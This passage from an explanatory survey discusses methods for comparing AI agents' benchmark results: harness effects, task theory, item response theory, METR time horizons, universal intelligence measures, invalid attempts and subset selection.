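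The type of task affects how much a harness can help. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger set of software repairs in every harness, so a better harness had little room to help. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude and GPT passed between 30% and 60% of tasks, and a single blocked command could ruin hours of work. But the research tasks did not produce large differences between harnesses, even though they lasted up to 12 hours. Those tasks started from a working program and gave partial credit for improving it, and taking the best of three attempts hid occasional breakdowns that an average of pass/fail results would include.

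Some models work better with particular harnesses, but this can change the order of two models only if the gap between their scores is smaller than the effect of the harness. A large lead that holds across several good harnesses is therefore evidence about the models, but a two-point lead in one harness is weak evidence, even if everybody used that harness.

### Choosing a comparison

A company that already has a harness and wants to choose a model for it should test the candidates in that harness. This follows the first position, and a model's better performance in another harness matters only if the company is willing to switch harnesses. A researcher who wants to rank models for general use has no obvious harness to choose. The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues consider valid is two models in two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Running each model-harness pair a second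 time, as Liu and Han recommend, shows whether a gap is larger than the variation between runs. If the ranking changes with the harness, the researcher should report both rankings, because averaging them would hide the change.

Someone buying a finished product should compare model-harness pairs, as in the third position, and include cost in the comparison. The buyer can't use the model without a harness, so it doesn't matter which part deserves the credit. In Liu and Han's study, a solved task with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. The result applies only to the versions tested, and Liu and Han cite a finding that some popular harnesses get more than two updates a day.

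An evaluator who wants to estimate the most a model can do should take the second position. For example, if a model fails at a dangerous task in a harness that hides error messages, that is only weak evidence that it can't do the task. The evaluator should try several harnesses and improve the best one. The resulting score is still only a lower bound, because somebody may later build a better harness.

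Picking the best harness and reporting its score on the same tasks exaggerates the gain, because the top score is probably partly due to luck. Yao and colleagues avoided this by choosing a harness for each model on some tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the average score. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness by studying another model's work on three tasks. The new harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but did not clearly help on other types of task. Comparing two models' upper limits also requires similar effort on each one's harness. Otherwise, the model whose developers spent longer tuning its harness may appear more capable than it is.

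## Whether agents must be given the same tasks at all

All the comparisons so far gave the agents the same tasks. Thórisson and colleagues give the usual reason: the agent, the task and the environment can all vary, so evaluators must hold the last two constant to attribute a difference in results to the agent. But they argue that no fixed set of tasks can serve for every comparison, because it would have to suit every AI system and distinguish between every pair of them. A chess program can't take a driving test, and a test that distinguishes between beginners is useless for ranking experts. Even a set that worked today would become obsolete as systems improved, and developers would build specialists that did well on it and on little else. Newer versions have already replaced Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose top ten agents were statistically tied.

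### Tasks on measured dimensions

Thórisson and colleagues want a theory of tasks like the theories that aircraft engineers use. An engineer knows how wind speed, cargo and runway length affect an aeroplane, and can therefore compare flights made under different conditions. A theory of tasks would describe each task by measured quantities, such as the time and energy it requires, how much the agent can observe, and how long feedback takes to arrive. Researchers could then test each agent on tasks that suit it and still compare the results.

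Their definitions start with a world, W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩. V is a set of variables, F the rules for how they change, S₀ the initial state, D the values each variable can take, and R a set of relations that always hold. A partial state gives only some of the variables a value or a range, so it covers many complete states. Partial states are more practical because measurements have errors and most variables don't matter for a given task.

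A goal state is a partial state that the agent should reach, and a failure state is one that it should avoid. A problem consists of an initial state, goal states and failure states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads through all the goal states and none of the failure states. A problem becomes a task when somebody assigns it to an agent. The task includes how the agent learns what to do, which may be from a description or only from rewards. Two agents that receive different instructions for the same problem therefore have different tasks.

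This scheme also treats achievement and maintenance as one kind of task. A goal state has to last long enough for somebody to detect it, so the two differ only in how long the agent must keep the world in that state.

In their example, a car with a mass of 2 stands at position 2 on a frictionless surface, with 10 units of energy. The agent observes the position and sets the power, between 0 and 10 units of energy per second. It has to get past position 10 before a deadline with some energy left. At constant power P, the car's speed and the distance it has covered after t seconds are

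speed = √(2Pt / mass) = √(Pt)

distance = ⅔ · √P · t^(3/2)

Setting the distance to 8 gives P = 144/t³, so the drive uses 144/t² units of energy. With a deadline of 5 seconds, four ways of driving compare as follows:

| Power | Arrival (seconds) | Energy left | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 until the fuel runs out after 1 second, then coasting | 2.863 | 0 | No, the tank is empty |
| 10 for 0.27 seconds, then coasting | 4.96 | 7.3 | Yes |
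| Slightly above 1.15 throughout | Just under 5 | 4.24 | Yes |
| 0.15 throughout | 9.865 | 8.52 | No, too late |

Thórisson and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the other two follow from the same equations. They call full power the fastest solution, but strictly speaking it fails because their goal requires some energy to remain. An agent that cut the power a moment earlier would succeed and arrive almost as quickly.

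They suggest measuring a task's difficulty by the share of all possible action sequences that solve it, which is the chance that an agent acting at random will succeed. Suppose an agent picks one power setting at random and keeps it until the car arrives or runs out of fuel. Settings from about 1.15 to 2.64 succeed, which is 15% of the range. If the car's mass is 3 instead of 2, only 4% succeed, so the task is harder by this measure. The shares for consecutive tasks multiply, so two of the original drives in a row, each with a full tank, would have a share of about 2%.

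The share of action sequences that succeed depends on which sequences we count. At a mass of 4, no constant setting succeeds, but a short burst at full power followed by coasting still does. How often random actions succeed can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent that uses information. If a lock has a million possible codes and the right one is written on the wall, an agent acting at random will almost certainly fail, but an agent that can read will open it immediately. The theory would therefore need several dimensions, and their importance would differ between agents.

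In 2016, Thórisson and colleagues wrote that work on this theory had only just begun. Current methods for comparing results on different tasks mostly place all tasks on a single scale of difficulty.

### Difficulty estimated from the agents' own results

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b on the same scale:

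chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if the task is one unit easier. A statistical program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's failure rate can't replace its estimated difficulty, because the failure rate also depends on how capable the agents that attempted the task were.

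Suppose agents A and B have attempted different sets of tasks, and agent C has attempted both. For simplicity, all tasks within a set are equally difficult:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | – |
| Agent B | – | 50% |
| Agent C | 50% | 20% |

C's odds of success are 1 to 1 on the first set and 1 to 4 on the second, so the second set is harder by ln 4, or 1.39 units. A's ability is 0.85 above the difficulty of the first set. B's ability equals the difficulty of the second set, so it is 1.39 above the difficulty of the first. B is therefore more capable than A, despite its lower pass rate. The formula predicts that B would pass 80% of the first set and A would pass 37% of the second.

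Suppose agent A takes one set of tasks, agent B takes a second set, and agent C takes both. Without C, A and B can't be compared, because adding the same number to B's ability and to the difficulty of the second set would leave every prediction unchanged. Item response theory therefore requires a chain of shared tasks or shared agents, and the comparison is only as reliable as that chain. If C is a specialist in the subject of the second set, the model will underestimate that set's difficulty and therefore B's ability.

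If every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model doesn't change the ranking. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark where each agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, ranking the agents by estimated ability gave the same order as ranking them by pass rate. The analysis also showed how much room the benchmark leaves for better agents, since the strongest agent had an estimated less than even chance of solving 66 of the tasks.

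The method is more useful when the table of results has gaps. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to such a table. For a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the fitted model gave the success the higher probability 93.7% of the time. The model had been fitted to these same results, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would predict the missing ones. The estimated difficulty also includes anything else that makes attempts fail, so a task whose checker rejects correct work counts as hard.

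The Rasch model's strongest assumption is that one number describes an agent's ability. If A has a higher ability than B, A must have the better chance on every task, which can't be right for a translator and a chess program because each is better at its own kind of task. The model also assumes that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as doubtful for some AI benchmarks. For example, ten tasks that all depend on one obscure software package provide much less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), many major agent benchmarks also don't publish the task-by-task results that the method needs.

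### Difficulty measured in human working time

METR fixes the difficulty of tasks by timing people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR collected over 800 attempts by skilled professionals on tasks that took from a second to 30 hours. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of t, the average time of the people who succeeded (the researchers estimated t for 21 tasks). For each agent, they then fitted

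chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task on which it has a 50% chance of succeeding, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. If h is one hour, β is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, the agent has a 73% chance on a half-hour task and a 27% chance on a two-hour task. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually a much shorter time.

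This scale, based on how long tasks take people, can be used to compare agents that have no informative tasks in common. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes, so a task that o3 sometimes fails is far too hard for GPT-2. Unlike item response theory, the scale doesn't require a third agent to attempt both agents' tasks, as long as someone has timed people on them.

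The people timed on each agent's tasks have to be comparable, though. When METR tested some of its own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If one agent's tasks were timed with contractors and another's with maintainers, this difference alone could reverse the agents' ranking.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how errors in the human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because most of these errors affect all agents similarly. This is much less true when agents are tested on different tasks, since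 the errors in the two sets of human times may differ.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's horizon therefore depends on which two-hour tasks the test includes. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated horizons changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation.

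The differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A horizon measured on programming would be a poor guide to how well a model does such work.

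Even within software, equal ratios of time don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) combines METR's approach with item response theory to estimate how task difficulty rises with the time humans take. It uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and doesn't assume a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. The fitted curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures used.

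This finding changes the distances between models more than their order. It also suggests that agents tested on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks faced much more similar challenges than the times imply. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not rise steadily beyond the longest tasks in the current data. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, so METR gave no precise horizons above that length. The November update added much longer tasks.

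*BRIDGE* (2026) links the two methods to avoid timing people on every benchmark. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from agents' results on several benchmarks, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to the time people take, and converts the other tasks' difficulties into human times. The conversion is correct only if the relation between difficulty and time is the same on every benchmark, and METR's results for different kinds of work give reason to doubt that.

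### An average over every computable environment

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that avoids selecting tasks by including all of them. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some reference machine. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The measure is an expected score like Goodwin's, but it averages over environments, weighted by simplicity, instead of over starting states.

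If agents could be scored this way, they wouldn't need the same tasks. Each could attempt its own random sample of environments, and their average scores would be comparable because the samples came from the same distribution. The same is true of any randomly generated benchmark tasks, such as the mazes in VeriWorld, though comparing agents on separate samples is less precise than a paired comparison on the same tasks.

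Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Researchers have approximated Υ by generating random environments, but Thórisson and colleagues object that such tasks are so abstract that they are hard to relate to the real world.

Jan Leike and Hutter raised a more basic problem in 2015. The weights depend on the reference machine, and the theory doesn't determine which machine to use. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long text. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a change of 30 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a billion. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which that agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. On such a machine, the environments with the most weight give low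 rewards to agents that act differently from that one.

They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because some environment rewards what the weaker-looking agent does. Ranking agents therefore requires weighting the environments, and the ranking depends on who chooses the weights. An evaluator could use an ordinary programming language as the reference machine, which would exclude the strangest cases, but that choice is also a judgement about which environments matter.

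*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies the same branch of mathematics to a narrower test, in which a program generates sequences for a model to work out. Its measure of difficulty, Kt, combines the length of a program that produces the sequence with that program's running time. A curve of each model's success against difficulty then gives its ability. A task's difficulty is known before any person or agent attempts it, but the results cover only sequence problems.

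### When some attempts don't count

Agents can also end up with different tasks by accident. A server may crash during one agent's attempt, or the record of an attempt may be incomplete. If the evaluator drops these attempts, each agent's average covers a different set of tasks.

Suppose agents A and B both pass 80% of 50 easy tasks and 40% of 50 hard ones. A's attempts are all valid, so it scores 60%. Half of B's attempts at the hard tasks are invalid, and it passes 40% of the rest, so it scores 50 out of 75, or 67%. B seems better only because its average includes fewer hard tasks. If the evaluator compares them on the 75 tasks for which both have valid attempts, they should both score about 67%.

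Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of comparison between agents in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*. One uses each agent's own valid tasks and whichever aspects of its work the evaluators could assess. The other uses only the tasks and aspects that are valid for every agent. They tested Codex, DSH and OpenClaw on 62 tasks, such as comparing the finances of two companies.

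In both comparisons, Codex averaged 7.2% more than OpenClaw, and DSH averaged 2.4% more than OpenClaw. The results matched because the researchers repaired faulty evaluations instead of dropping them, so all 62 tasks ended up valid for all three agents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much different task sets can distort a comparison.

An evaluator might have to drop many attempts. Of the 186 records, 48.4% initially failed a check on the grading, 18.8% on the reference information, and 15.1% on the evidence. If the grading faults were unrelated, discarding every record that had one would have left only about 9 of the 62 tasks valid for all three agents. The experts' corrections also reduced DSH's lead over OpenClaw from 1.8 points to 0.8.

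Using only the tasks that every agent validly attempted discards more data as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents has invalid attempts at a random 5% of the tasks, only 60% of the tasks are valid for all ten. Comparing two agents at a time keeps more of the data, and item response theory can use all of it. But if crashes are more common on hard tasks, the remaining tasks will be mostly easy, and we will learn little about how the agents compare on hard ones.

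The evaluator also needs to know why an attempt is invalid. If B's 25 missing attempts ended because B filled the machine's memory, they are failures, and B's score should be 50%. If they ended because the provider's server broke down, the evaluator can run them again. The evaluator should set this rule before seeing the scores, because deciding afterwards makes it easy to favour one agent.

### Running only some of the tasks

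An evaluator who accepts that agents need common tasks may still not need all of them. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, has no effect on their order. In item response theory, the information that a task provides about an agent's ability, in the Rasch model, is

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%.

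*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simple rule: test new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Ndzomga applied the rule to published results from eight benchmarks, choosing the tasks without using the results of the agents being tested. On the seven benchmarks where the rule was usable, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shrank from 89 tasks to 39, and the agents' ranking on those 39 had a correlation of at least 0.975 with the full ranking. On Online Mind2Web, the rule saved a median of $189 per agent.

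Choosing tasks at random worked as well on average as the rule for Terminal-Bench, with a correlation of 0.98. But on CoreBench Hard, where agents try to reproduce research results, the average correlation was 0.90 for the rule and 0.78 for random subsets, and the worst random subset reached only 0.59. Choosing the hardest tasks did worst overall, because agents that all fail can't be ranked. The rule was unusable on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates in the required range.

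Subsets of tasks predicted agents' ranking much better than their scores. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, R², a measure of how well the subset predicts full scores (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Someone who needs to know what share of the work an agent can do should therefore run every task. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), which does try to recover full scores, found that picking only the most informative tasks makes full scores harder to recover, because those tasks tend to be too difficult and too similar to each other. Its method draws tasks from several levels of difficulty.

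In the test with unfamiliar harnesses, about 10% of pairs still came out in the wrong order, probably mostly pairs with similar scores. The subset's results also came from the same attempts as the full results, so a lucky pass raised an agent's score in both. Agreement with a fresh run of the full benchmark would probably be lower.

A subset also gets out of date. Tasks that half of last year's agents passed may be easy for all of this year's. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full set of tasks to check the ranking, and selecting a new subset after a large jump in ability. Selecting the first subset requires full results from at least five to ten agents, and closer to fifteen for a stable choice. If some agents attempt both the old and the new subset, they can serve as agent C and connect the two sets of results.
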